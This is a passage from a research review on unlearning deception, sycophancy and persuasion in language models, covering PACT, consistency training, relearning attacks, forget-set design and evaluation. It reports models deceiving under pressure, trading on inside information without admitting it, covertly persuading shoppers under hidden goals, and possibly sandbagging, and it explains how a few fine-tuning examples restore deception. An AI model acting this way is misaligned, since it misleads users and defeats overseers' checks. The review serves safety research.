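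A remaining drawback was that PACT made the models less likely to agree when the user suggested the correct answer. Agreement fell from 88.9 to 52.8 percent for the DeepSeek model and from 91.5 to 77.0 percent for QwQ. Most of the change came on questions that the models couldn't answer by themselves, where they had previously deferred to the user, so some developers might welcome it.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, found a similar drawback in a closely related approach. Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not the prompt contains a hint, such as "I believe the answer is B". The team compared four versions on two smaller models. The models learned to give hints less weight but not to tell correct hints from wrong ones, so correct hints generally lost about as much influence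 as wrong ones.

The protection also usually weakened when a hint came after the answer options, since all the hints in training had come before the question. A shopping assistant trained to resist a sales goal in its system prompt might therefore still follow one in a web page it reads halfway through a conversation. Tang and Khanna got better results on their larger models, which they tested with pressure from the user instead of the system prompt. After distillation, the share of questions on which automatic checks flagged deception fell from 64.8 to 10.2 percent for the DeepSeek model and from 23.3 to 9.6 percent for QwQ.

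The training carried over less well to other forms of deception. In a simulated trading job, distillation made both models less likely to trade illegally on inside information, but no more likely to admit it when they did.

### Ten examples bring most of the deception back

Tang and Khanna then retrained the PACT models on ten deceptive answers, one per training step, to questions that the unlearning had not covered. Automatic checks had flagged deception on 2.9 percent of QwQ's test questions after PACT. The retraining raised this to 71.8 percent, about the same as the original model's 71.1. The DeepSeek model's rate rose from 6.8 to 77.7 percent, above its original 63.1. Retraining on ten examples from the forget set instead raised the rate to 59.3 percent for QwQ and 78.6 percent for the DeepSeek model.

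Teaching deception from scratch would presumably take longer than reteaching it. To check this, the team gave the original models ten deceptive examples and looked only at questions on which those models had stayed honest. QwQ then deceived on 44 percent of these questions and the DeepSeek model on 31 percent. Relearning was therefore faster than learning, which suggests that deception had only been suppressed. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, since the original models may have stayed honest on those questions because they were most confident of the answers.

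Ordinary further training did not have the same effect. After 100 steps of training on honest answers to related questions, the distilled models were still almost as honest as before, so a company that updates its own model would probably not bring the deception back by accident.

The team used probes to look for an explanation. After distillation, a probe could still tell pressured prompts from neutral ones with 93 to 99 percent accuracy. In a late layer, the activations for pressured prompts had moved far in the opposite direction from before. The model seems to have kept its response to pressure and added a late-layer correction that a few training steps can cancel.

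Gupta and colleagues found that consistency training also leaves the original mechanism in use. They already knew that a hint reaches the answer through a few attention heads, which are components that carry information from one token to another. Resetting those heads to the values they would have had without the hint eliminated 60 to 91 percent of the remaining hint-induced errors. If the training had removed the mechanism, resetting the heads would have made little difference.

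Tang and Khanna made the change harder to undo with a hardening method. At each step, the method simulates an attacker who trains the model on a deceptive answer 16 times, then adjusts the weights so that the model would still be honest after the attack. This takes ten times as much computing per step. When they added it to counterfactual distillation, ten examples from the forget set raised flagged deception only to 4.0 percent in QwQ and 10.7 percent in the DeepSeek model.

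The protection was limited. QwQ reached about 86 percent after training on 25 examples, although the DeepSeek model reached only 24 percent. An attacker who tripled the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the weights, needed only ten examples to reach 72.9 percent in QwQ and 49.5 percent in the DeepSeek model.

Hardening also worsened context blindness. Compared with distillation on the same examples, it lowered QwQ's success at following system instructions from 89.4 to 70.6 percent and the DeepSeek model's from 64.2 to 45.0 percent. After hardening, QwQ kept 2 secrets instead of 20, but the DeepSeek model kept 12 instead of 5. The team has not yet combined hardening with PACT, so it is unknown whether a model could resist relearning and still use its system prompt properly.

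### A contrast for covert persuasion

A developer could adapt the contrastive forget set to hidden salesmanship by giving a shopping assistant the same customer's question twice, once with a system prompt telling it to secretly promote a product and once without. This might be worth doing because *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that models told to persuade covertly succeeded with 40.7 percent of shoppers, and most of the attempts went unnoticed. The success rate was 20.5 points higher when models could persuade however they liked.

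Training like PACT's could then teach the model to recognise the hidden goal and answer the customer's question on its merits. The retain set would have to include legitimate business instructions, such as recommending only items in stock, because context blindness might otherwise make the assistant ignore those too. It would also include open requests for advocacy, such as campaign speeches and cover letters. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) applies a related method to political manipulation and is probably the nearest published work to unlearning covert persuasion.

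Such training would leave the skill of persuasion in place, and the retain set would help to preserve it. That would suit a company that wants its assistant to write speeches on request but never sell covertly. It would not stop fraud gangs from using the model, since they openly ask for help with writing. If the deception results apply here, anyone with the weights could restore the covert selling with a handful of examples.

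Building the forget set would also be harder for persuasion than for deception. Tang and Khanna could check whether an answer had changed from true to false, but a sales pitch can mislead a customer without any false statements. The developer would need another sign that the model's behaviour had flipped, such as a change in which product it recommends. Ling and colleagues did not need true answers because they could count how often a model agreed with the user. Even with true answers, Tang and Khanna's filter for questions the model knew was unreliable. When they repeated the neutral questions, the DeepSeek model gave mostly correct answers on only 47 percent of those it had supposedly known.

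Hidden persuasion is also easy to overlook. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes assistants given either an open or a hidden goal. Open-source models pushed the customer in 54.1 percent of replies when the goal was open and in 26.2 percent when they had to hide it. When told to hide it by giving only plain facts in a calm tone, they still pushed the customer in 21.4 percent. In one of the study's detection tasks, a detector trained on openly pushy replies scored 61.2 percent on covert ones, where 50 is no better than guessing. Training it on covert replies raised the score to 95.5 percent. A forget set made of obvious sales talk might therefore miss covert persuasion.

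Persuasion that nobody has asked for, even secretly, is a different problem because there is no instruction to add or remove. In an early trial, Tang and Khanna found usable examples of flattery in 18 percent of cases when they told the DeepSeek model to please the user, but in only 2 to 3 percent when they didn't. How often a model persuades unasked also depends on the subject. In its first replies, the unmodified model tested by Chang and colleagues didn't try to persuade users of plainly harmful claims, but it sometimes argued for controversial ones.

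Unlearning sycophancy would probably not solve the problem of unprompted persuasion. Chang and colleagues also pushed the model's activations separately towards sycophancy, evil and making things up. None of these changes had much effect on its overall rate of unprompted persuasion. But these experiments added traits, and removing one might have a different effect.

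## How would an attempt to unlearn persuasion be set up and judged?

An attempt to unlearn persuasion would need texts that represent persuasion, texts that represent what the model should keep, and a test of whether its arguments had become less convincing. Researchers have built usable versions of each for other purposes, but how they would work together can only be inferred.

### Pairing persuasive texts with neutral ones

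A forget set of persuasive essays alone would mostly make the model forget their topics, since most of the words in an essay on bus fares are about buses. Each persuasive text therefore needs a partner in the retain set with the same claim, facts and length. Here is an invented example of a persuasive text:

> Why should anyone here pay £3 for a bus to work? For £4 million a year, the council can cut the fare to £2, as a nearby town did, and passenger numbers there jumped by 12 percent. Tell your councillor to vote yes in May.

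Its partner aims only to inform:

> The council is considering cutting the bus fare from £3 to £2, which would cost £4 million a year. After a nearby town made the same cut, passenger numbers there rose by 12 percent. Councillors will vote on the proposal in May.

Both texts have 45 words and the same figures. In the combined loss $L_f + \lambda L_r$, the forget term makes "passenger numbers" less probable and the retain term makes it more probable, so their effects roughly cancel out. The opening question, the word "jumped" and the call to action occur only in the persuasive text, so nothing cancels the forget term's effect on them. Tang and Khanna's contrastive forget set for deception works on a similar principle.

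The drawback of matching the facts is that the retain set then protects them, and facts persuaded people better than rhetoric in the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. To target the choice of facts, a developer could add pairs of texts based on the same list of ten facts. The persuasive text would use the four most favourable facts, and the neutral text would use a representative selection. Each fact would also have to appear in many neutral texts, or the model might forget the favourable ones.

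### Persuasiveness is hard to vary by itself

Writing thousands of pairs by hand would be slow, so a developer would probably have a language model write them. In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024), Pauli, Augenstein and Assent had three models rewrite short texts, such as news excerpts and debate remarks, to be either more or less persuasive at a similar length. Three people then judged each of the 2,697 pairs.

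Even so, less persuasive rewrites tended to be shorter than the originals, and more persuasive ones a little longer. The difference in length alone correlated with the annotators' ratings at 0.388. A model trained on such pairs to unlearn persuasion could lower its loss partly by writing less.

The annotators' ratings matched the models' instructions more often when the models had to tone a text down than when they had to make it more persuasive. It may therefore work better to start with persuasive texts and have a model neutralise them. But the annotators rated only how persuasive the language was, and Pauli and colleagues did not measure whether it changed anyone's mind.

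Persuasive and neutral texts of the same length can still differ in other ways. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o explain predictions, such as whether a student would pass a course, in a neutral, a persuasive or an extremely persuasive style. The explanations had similar lengths and reading levels, but the extremely persuasive ones contained exaggerated and manipulative language. Exaggeration is a common persuasive technique, so it is hard to say whether this difference is a flaw in the matching or part of the skill to be unlearned. Marusich and colleagues also warn that limiting a model's length can make its text less persuasive, so strict matching might weaken the persuasive text in each pair.

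Some matched pairs already exist on social media. Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, found about 1.57 million pairs of tweets in which one tweet got more likes than the other. In most pairs, the same company posted two similar messages within 45 days. In about 265,000 pairs, the tweets have no images and are very close in meaning. These pairs control well for the author and audience, but likes are a poor measure of persuasion, since people can like an advertisement without buying anything.

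### What synthetic forget sets can do

A forget set also needs variety. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could supply that variety. Given only the name of a subject, GPT-4o-mini listed ten subfields, then wrote 20 points on each subfield for each of four kinds of reader, from primary school pupils to doctoral students. It expanded every point into five short textbook chapters, 4,000 in all, and the 20,000 longest sentences became the forget set.

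Across several methods and models, these sets often worked nearly as well as the expert-made ones for hazardous knowledge, but some results were much weaker. With RMU on Llama-3-8B, the experts' texts cut accuracy on WMDP biology from 71.0 to 27.8 percent, while the synthetic textbook cut it only to 49.2 percent. A simpler synthetic set, made by asking for key facts, had no effect.

For the Harry Potter novels, the synthetic textbook worked better as a forget set than excerpts from the books. With the excerpts, RMU cut Llama's score on a Harry Potter quiz from 75.6 to 36.8 percent, but it also cut the score on school maths problems from 75.3 to 20.6 percent. With the textbook, the quiz score fell to 26.2 percent, about the level of guessing, and the maths score fell only to 73.3 percent.

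Zhu and colleagues tested synthetic sets only for bodies of knowledge, so their results don't show whether such a set can represent a skill. Their outline would be easy to adapt, though. A model could list subjects, audiences and situations, then write a persuasive and a neutral text for each combination. The resulting set would still represent only the kinds of persuasion that the model generated.

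### Existing collections of persuasive text

Anthropic's 2024 dataset contains arguments of about 250 words, written by people or by models, for 56 claims on 28 topics. People were unlikely to have firm views on these topics, which included the regulation of AI companions. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it, then rated their support again. The study had 3,832 participants, but only three rated each argument. If individual changes had a standard deviation of one point, the average of three would have a standard error of about 0.6 points, which is large given that most people changed their rating by one point or not at all.

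The scores work better for comparing large groups of arguments than for identifying the most persuasive ones. Models were most persuasive overall when the researchers allowed them to invent facts and sources, so a forget set of high-scoring arguments might partly target fabrication. The dataset also doesn't pair its arguments with neutral counterparts.

PersuasionForGood records what people did as well as what they thought. For *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) collected 1,017 typed conversations among 1,285 people. In each conversation, one participant asked another to donate part of their pay to Save the Children, and in 545 of them the person agreed to give something. The team labelled the persuasion strategies in 300 conversations, sentence by sentence. Four research assistants reached good agreement (a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.70, where 1 is perfect) after discussing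 their differences and revising the categories, so consistent labels are possible, at least for one narrow task. But since every conversation is about the same charity, a model could meet the forget objective by becoming unable to discuss Save the Children.

DailyPersuasion, the dataset introduced in *Persuading across Diverse Domains* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2024), has far more variety. It contains about 76,000 conversations written by GPT-4, covering 13,000 situations, such as a woman persuading her stressed roommate to cook, in 35 areas of life. Annotators checked 100 of the conversations and found 96 natural and true to the situation. But GPT-4 wrote both sides, so a character who gives in does so only because GPT-4 wrote it that way. The team also filtered out harmful subjects, so a developer worried about fraud would find few relevant examples.

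A developer could combine these sources by taking situations from DailyPersuasion, writing a matched pair of persuasive and neutral texts for each, and keeping PersuasionForGood for testing. Before any unlearning, it would make sense to show the persuasive texts to one group of readers and the neutral texts to another. If both groups changed their minds equally, the forget set would not represent persuasion.

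### What the model should keep

The retain set must cover much more than the neutral partners. It should include explanations whose facts favour one side, such as a summary of a successful vaccine trial. It should also include urgent advice, because a model should still press someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, and fiction, because a novelist may need a character who flatters or threatens people.

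Users also need to recognise manipulation by others. Someone might paste in an email that demands a bank transfer within the hour and ask whether it is a scam. Training on such examples should score only the model's answer, because scoring its predictions of the email's text would also teach it to write scams. RMU distorts the activations for forget-set text whether the model is reading or writing, so a model treated with RMU might be unable to understand the email.

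Persuasive writing that a user requests, such as a campaign speech, belongs in the retain set only if the aim is to stop unrequested or hidden persuasion. If the aim is to remove the skill itself, training on excellent speeches would teach the model the skill it is supposed to lose. Any advocacy in the retain set could then be only plain statements of one side's case, and users would have to accept weaker speeches.

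### Ratings by people and models

In the cheapest tests, people or models rate how persuasive a text's language is. Pauli and colleagues had annotators judge which of two texts used more persuasive language and by how much, and agreement between them was moderate (alpha = 0.61). The team then trained a small model to predict these ratings, and its predictions correlated at 0.845 with the annotators' averages. A developer could score thousands of texts this way, but the scores would measure style rather than the effect on readers.

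Anthropic tried using models in place of human readers, giving them arguments and recording whether their stated views changed. The results did not correlate well with results from people. The researchers suggest that models may favour their own arguments or agree too readily with whatever they read. Jin and colleagues found closer agreement using GPT-4, whose choice between two simulated conversations matched human labels 85 percent of the time. But the people who gave those labels were also judging conversations they hadn't taken part in, so the match doesn't show that GPT-4 can predict who will be persuaded.

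Ratings could still help a developer discard bad settings before running a trial. But the best-scoring of hundreds of settings may score well only because it happens to suit the rating model, so the final test should use people.

### Google DeepMind's test of manipulation

Another option is to count manipulative techniques in a model's replies. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured a model's propensity to manipulate and its efficacy at changing people's beliefs and behaviour. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India.

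The studies covered public policy, finance and health. Participants first rated their views from 0 to 100 on questions such as whether police should use live facial recognition, how to split money between a safe and a risky fund, or which of two food supplements to take. About two-thirds then talked with the model for at least five turns. The rest, who served as the comparison group, read cards that favoured one side.

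The model always had a hidden goal. In the "explicit" condition, the team told it to use manipulative techniques. In the "non-explicit" condition, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive people or invent facts. Afterwards, participants gave their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, as participants learned at the end.

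The team counted a belief as flipped if it crossed the midpoint of the scale towards the model's goal, and as strengthened if it moved at least halfway from its starting point to the end of the scale that the person already favoured. The results are odds ratios, where 1 would mean that the model did no better than the cards. In public policy, 232 of the 508 people who initially disagreed with the non-explicit model's position switched sides, which gives odds of 232 to 276, or 0.84. With the cards, 174 of 553 switched, which gives odds of 0.46. The odds ratio is 0.84 / 0.46, or about 1.83.

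The table gives the odds ratios for the explicit condition, then the non-explicit one.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Belief flipped | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Petition signed or advice sought | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Money committed | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

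The model was clearly better than the cards at changing beliefs about policy and finance, but its effect on behaviour was smaller and not always statistically significant. In health, it did better than the cards only at flipping beliefs, and only in the explicit condition. India's results differed from those of the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons.

To measure propensity, the team had a language model look for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear and false urgency, in the policy conversations. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 percent of replies in the explicit condition and 8.8 percent in the non-explicit condition, but the two conditions did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes. Appeals to fear or guilt were correlated with less success, and attacks on other groups with more. These correlations do not show that the cues caused the outcomes,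 and the team did not correct them for the number of comparisons.

An unlearning method could therefore cut manipulative cues by more than two-thirds and leave the model just as persuasive. The counts also depend on the judge, which was 95 percent accurate on clear examples but agreed with people on only 57 percent of a set chosen to include difficult cases. Cue counts are a reasonable measure of a tendency to manipulate, but they can't replace a measure of opinion change.

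### How many people a trial needs

The most direct test of skill is a randomized trial, in which chance decides whether a participant talks with the original or the unlearned model. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of people's final ratings and $d$ is the smallest difference the trial should detect. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, and the 0.84 from 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of size $d$.

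Suppose the original model shifts opinions by 9.4 points, which is between the effects Hackenburg and colleagues found for two versions of GPT-4o, and the developer hopes to halve this to 4.7. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the test needs $n = 2 \times 400 \times 7.84 / 4.7^2$, or about 284 people per group. Detecting a fall of one point would take about 6,270 per group.

A single trial of 568 people is affordable, but comparing 20 versions of the model with the original would take nearly 6,000 people, even if each version halved the effect. Adjusting for participants' initial ratings would reduce the required numbers by 64 percent if initial and final ratings had a correlation of 0.8.

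A small trial also can't show that the skill is gone. With 284 people per group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups' average opinions is about 3.3 points either way. Even if people who talked with the unlearned model ended up with the same average opinion as a control group, the model could still have about a third of its original effect.

### Telling lost skill from other failures

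A model's average effect could fall from 9.4 to 4.7 points without any loss of skill. This would happen if it refused half of all requests to persuade, the refusals changed nobody's mind, and it argued as well as before in the rest. The developer should therefore report refusals separately and repeat the test with requests that are less likely to trigger them, such as "List the strongest reasons for lower bus fares". The developer could also train the refusals away before the test, as Dalmiere and colleagues did with Llama 3.1. Leaving refusals out of the analysis would be a mistake, because the topics the model didn't refuse might be easier to argue.

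A model that wrote incoherently would also persuade less. To check for this, researchers can have both the original and the unlearned model write persuasive texts and informative ones. Suppose the original moves opinions by 9.4 points when it tries to persuade and by 5 when it only informs. If the unlearned model moves them by about 5 points in both cases, it can probably still inform people but no longer gains anything by trying to persuade. If it moves them by only 1 point in both cases, it has probably become worse at writing in general.

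General exams can miss this kind of damage. With a poorly chosen cybersecurity forget set, Zhu and colleagues cut Mistral-7B's accuracy on hazardous questions from 41.5 to 27.0 percent. Its MMLU score did not fall, but its accuracy on school maths problems dropped from 50.2 to 4.5 percent. Running the same unlearning method on a forget set unrelated to persuasion would be a useful extra control. If this weakened the model's arguments just as much, the cause would be general damage.

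The health results from Akbulut and colleagues show that a low score can be hard to interpret. Participants found the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health than on the other subjects, and the team suspects that safety training made it stick closely to its instructions. The cards also worked unusually well in health, strengthening the beliefs of 58 percent of eligible readers, compared with 17 percent in finance. A model looks less persuasive against a stronger baseline, so the original and unlearned models should be compared with the same one.

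Participants may also report a change of opinion just to be polite. Anthropic checked for this with arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and found almost no change. A similar check would show whether participants in a trial had been persuaded or were only being polite.

The hardest failure to rule out is deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, in which the model keeps the skill but argues weakly when asked to persuade. Unlearning could teach this, because the training penalises persuasive replies to such requests. To check for it, the developer could disguise the request as a speech in a play, put examples of strong arguments in the prompt, or generate a dozen replies and test the best one. The skill is still there if any of these restores the original effect. Since the developer might fail to find the right prompt, a stronger test would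 be to retrain the model briefly on persuasive text.

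## How much would it damage the model's other writing?

Unlearning persuasion could make a model worse at advice, teaching, fiction and any other writing that has to convince a reader. The damage would depend on how much the model uses the same internal features to persuade and to explain. No one appears to have measured it directly. Experiments in unlearning other skills and knowledge suggest that a narrow change can leave most general abilities intact, but few of them tested how well the models wrote afterward.

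### Shared directions

*Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* describes a simple case of collateral damage. Researchers trained a model not to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". This also made the model less likely to complete "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome", and the effect was about 75 percent as strong. The effect was very weak in languages with other alphabets, so the researchers suspect the model was mostly forgetting what the English word "capital" means.

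Something similar could happen with persuasion. Training can make a persuasive essay less probable by weakening anything that helped produce it, including the model's tendency to give reasons.

Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, offer a way to measure how much two abilities share. They represent the target ability as a small set of directions in a model's activations, and the abilities to be kept as another set. The overlap between the sets is

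$$\Omega = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\cos^2\theta_i$$

Here $r$ is the number of target directions, and the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the two sets after matching their directions as closely as possible. The overlap is 0 if the sets are at right angles and 1 if the retained set contains all of the target.

Suppose a model has one direction for persuasion and one for explanation. If they are 60 degrees apart, their overlap, measured as the squared cosine of the angle, is 0.25. A method could then delete the other three-quarters of the persuasion direction without affecting the explanation direction. If they are only 20 degrees apart, the overlap is about 0.88. Only about 12 percent of the persuasion direction is separate, so the developer must either leave most of it in place or delete something that explanations need.

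### LOCUS

Das and Roy built an unlearning method, LOCUS, that tries to change only what is separate. It has three stages.

The first stage finds the parts of the model that matter most for the target. A language model rewrites each hazardous question as a harmless one on the same topic. The program then swaps activations between the two versions, one component at a time, and measures how much each swap changes the model's preference for the right answer. It keeps the most influential 20 percent of components, repeats the search inside them, and selects about 1 percent of their weights for editing.

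In the second stage, the program subtracts the activations for each harmless question from those for the hazardous question paired with it. The main directions in these differences represent the hazardous ability. The program removes from these directions any overlap with the directions for ordinary text, then edits the weights so that the selected components respond less to what remains.

The third stage is 100 steps of further training against the target. At each step, the program estimates which changes would affect performance on harmless text and removes them from the update.

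On Qwen3-8B, LOCUS lowered average accuracy on WMDP from 62.1 to 38.9 percent. The model kept 95.8 percent of its general performance, averaged over four multiple-choice tests and perplexity on Wikipedia articles. Gradient ascent lowered WMDP accuracy to a similar 39.8 percent. Das and Roy report that the model kept 87.4 percent of its general performance with gradient ascent, but the five scores they list average about 79 percent, so the advantage of LOCUS may be larger than they state. Perplexity rose from 8.42 to 8.91 with LOCUS and to 14.85 with gradient ascent.

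The overlap between hazardous and general abilities ranged from 0.19 to 0.32 across three models. This is low enough to leave room for a selective edit but well above chance. In Qwen, random directions would overlap by less than 0.02 on average, because its activations have 4,096 dimensions and the retained set used at most 64 directions. Overlaps between the hazardous subjects were lower, at 0.08 to 0.10, and unlearning biology lowered Qwen's cybersecurity score by only half a point.

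The good results came mainly from finding the right components. Removing the overlap raised retained performance only from 94.8 to 95.7 percent at about 43 percent accuracy on WMDP, although it helped more when the unlearning was stronger.

Qwen scored 37.8 percent in biology after unlearning with LOCUS, above the 25 percent expected from guessing, so some of the hazardous knowledge remained. Fine-tuning on 100 biology questions raised the score to 44.5 percent after 25 steps and 58.4 percent after 100, close to the 64.8 percent Qwen scored before unlearning. When the unlearning was done with gradient ascent, fine-tuning brought the score back to 61.0 percent within 25 steps.

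These results may not carry over to persuasion. All three targets were hazardous knowledge, and none of the general tests required the model to write anything. The first stage also relies on right answers. A developer could instead use the difference between the probabilities the model assigns to a persuasive text and its neutral counterpart, but no one seems to have tried this.

### Skipping harmful updates

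*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler way to protect other abilities. The method changes a weight only when the change that would help the model forget is in the same direction as the change that would improve it on the retain set.

Suppose forgetting would change four weights by +3, −2, +1 and −4, while training on the retain set would change them by +1, +2, −1 and −2. The program makes only the changes of +3 and −4, because only those have the same sign in both lists. Most other methods make all four changes and then try to repair the damage by training on the retain set. The team argues that preventing the damage is better because a trained model's weights are already close to their best values, so restoring them after careless changes takes a lot of computing.

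Sondej and colleagues tested MUDMAN on Python code and biology, using models with up to about a billion weights. After retraining, it outperformed an earlier method, TAR, by 40 percent, and skipping harmful changes accounted for most of the gain. To check other abilities, the team measured only how well the models predicted Wikipedia text and how they scored on MMLU.

They also removed comments and documentation from the Python code so that the model wouldn't unlearn English too. A persuasive essay has no equivalent part to remove, because it is English throughout. If the model uses many of the same weights to persuade and to explain, the two sets of changes would often conflict, and the program would skip much of the unlearning. This would protect the model's ability to explain, but it would also preserve its persuasive skill.

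The team warns in its progress report that tendencies are harder to separate from general capabilities than facts are. In an early trial on a tendency to make threats, the team's more selective approach damaged the model's predictions of Wikipedia text less than the baseline did, but fine-tuning could still bring the threats back.

### What exams and perplexity miss

A model's behaviour can change drastically while its test scores stay almost the same, so RMU's small effect on MMLU and MT-Bench scores is less reassuring than it looked. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) altered RMU to push activations for hazardous texts in a meaningful direction instead of a random one. When they used a direction associated with refusal, Llama-3-8B went from refusing 3.8 percent of harmless requests to refusing all of them, while its MMLU score fell only from 63.8 to 62.5 percent.

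Other directions had different side effects. With a direction for positive sentiment, Zephyr-7B recognised 43.9 percent of negative sentences as negative, down from 82.5 percent. A direction for truthfulness raised Mistral-7B's score on one version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 28.2 to 34.1 percent.

The team produced these side effects on purpose, and random directions usually had much less influence. In one exception, a random direction left Mistral unable to give a valid label to 93 percent of positive sentences.

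This work suggests a way to avoid the gibberish that RMU produces. A developer could push the activations for persuasive essays in a direction that represents neutral prose. But these experiments used forget sets about biology and cybersecurity, and the side effects appeared in unrelated tasks. A push towards neutrality could likewise flatten the model's fiction.

MMLU can't detect such a change because each answer is a single letter. Perplexity covers whole texts, but researchers usually measure it on Wikipedia articles, which contain little advice or argument. It is also an average, so a large change to a few words may barely affect it. Suppose "because", "although" and "therefore" make up one word in a hundred, and unlearning makes them ten times less probable but leaves the rest unchanged. The model might no longer be able to write a sound argument, yet perplexity would rise by only 2.3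 percent, compared with the 5.8 percent rise that LOCUS caused in Qwen.

### Tests of writing

Unlearning studies rarely score creative or open-ended writing, but Ling and colleagues did. Besides using LitBench, the model that predicts which stories readers will prefer, they had a commercial model mark the fiction on a test called Creative Writing v3. They did the same for models trained against sycophancy with DPO, which is not an unlearning method.

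| Model | Training | Creative Writing v3 | Preferred to original by LitBench (%) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 40.2 | – | 65.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 34.2 | 48.9 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | Unlearning | 42.0 | 88.2 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 31.1 | – | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DPO | 20.7 | 50.2 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unlearning | 34.2 | 70.5 | 74.0 |

DPO cut Qwen's Creative Writing score by a third but didn't change its MMLU score. On LitBench, the other writing test, Qwen's stories scored about as well after DPO as before. A developer who relied only on MMLU or LitBench would have concluded that DPO had done no harm.

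Unlearning sycophancy improved the scores on both writing tests, so removing a tendency doesn't have to damage a model's prose. Persuasion may be harder to remove without damage, because writing a story rarely requires the model to flatter the user but often requires it to have one character talk another into something.

Other studies mostly check whether the model can still write readable text. *ICU-Bench* (2026), which covers models that process images as well as text, uses a language model to score each short answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, regardless of whether it is helpful or correct. *ReLearn* (2025) rates relevance and fluency from 1 to 5. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) measures the variety of two- and three-word sequences, which helps detect the repetitive text that gradient ascent can produce.

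These checks would catch a model that had stopped making sense. But a clear, dull essay that convinces nobody could still get full marks for fluency. The measure of variety could even penalise good writing, since speakers often repeat a phrase for effect.

### Searching for unexpected damage

A developer can't test every kind of writing, so it would help to know which kinds unlearning is likely to have damaged. In *REVIVING YOUR MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) compare a model's activations before and after unlearning. They run both versions on general text and train a small network to describe the activations in terms of roughly 100,000 features. A language model then labels each feature based on the passages that activate it most. Features that have become weaker suggest what the model has lost.

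After RMU had removed hazardous knowledge from three models, this method predicted with 92 to 98 percent accuracy which MMLU subjects their scores had fallen in, compared with 47 percent for random guessing. The method might also show whether features for comparing options or answering objections had weakened. However, the team checked the method's predictions about unlearning only against exam subjects and examined a single layer, whereas persuasion may involve many.

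*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) compares the writing directly. Both versions of the model answer the same prompts, and a language model describes how their replies differ. A second language model then uses that description to identify which version wrote each new reply. Its success is scored from 0.5 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect).

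In one test, unlearning the Harry Potter books made a model's text about named people and things vaguer and less factual. The effect was mild, and no description scored above 0.644. Learning from another model's written reasoning changed a model much more broadly, and the descriptions in that case averaged 0.74 on one set of prompts.

This approach suits persuasion because the developer doesn't need to guess what the damage will be. If an unlearned model hedged more or gave fewer examples, the comparison could detect that. The prompts would have to include requests for advice, teaching and fiction, since the method can only find differences that appear in the models' responses.

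### Persuasive techniques in ordinary answers

Language models often use persuasive techniques even when nobody has asked them to persuade. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated 6,000 conversations between users and five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The conversations began with questions based on 40 Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations. In some conversations the models were told to persuade, but in the rest they were only answering the user.

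A language model searched the replies for 40 persuasive techniques. At least one appeared in 7,654 of the 7,657 replies written without instructions to persuade, and in 63.4 percent of 372 popular human comments on the original posts.

The most common technique was an appeal to logic, which appeared in 68.9 percent of the models' replies and 22.6 percent of the human comments. It was more common in simple explanations (82.0 percent) than in conversations about politics (75.9 percent). In conversations about mental health, the most common technique was encouragement (53.1 percent).

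Poungpeth and colleagues caution that a reply can contain a technique without being persuasive. The categories are also broad, and "logical appeal" presumably covers much ordinary reasoning. But a developer who used this list to collect a forget set would still include nearly every answer, and training the model to unlearn them all would remove its ability to answer questions.

Explicit instructions to persuade changed the mix of techniques. Appeals to logic rose only to 77.4 percent, but framing (presenting something in a particular light) rose from 34.3 to 52.7 percent. Techniques that encourage the user to reflect fell from 21.3 to 3.7 percent. Framing may be a better target than reasoning because it distinguishes instructed persuasion more clearly from ordinary answers. Removing it would still affect many ordinary answers, since about a third of them already used it.

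### Which writing is most exposed?

The audit suggests that advice would be one of the first kinds of writing to get worse. Suppose a tenant asks whether to sign a lease on a flat with mould on the bedroom wall. A good answer recommends against signing until the landlord has fixed the mould, and puts the most important reason first. A model that had lost its persuasive skill might list facts about mould and leases and leave the tenant to work out what to do.

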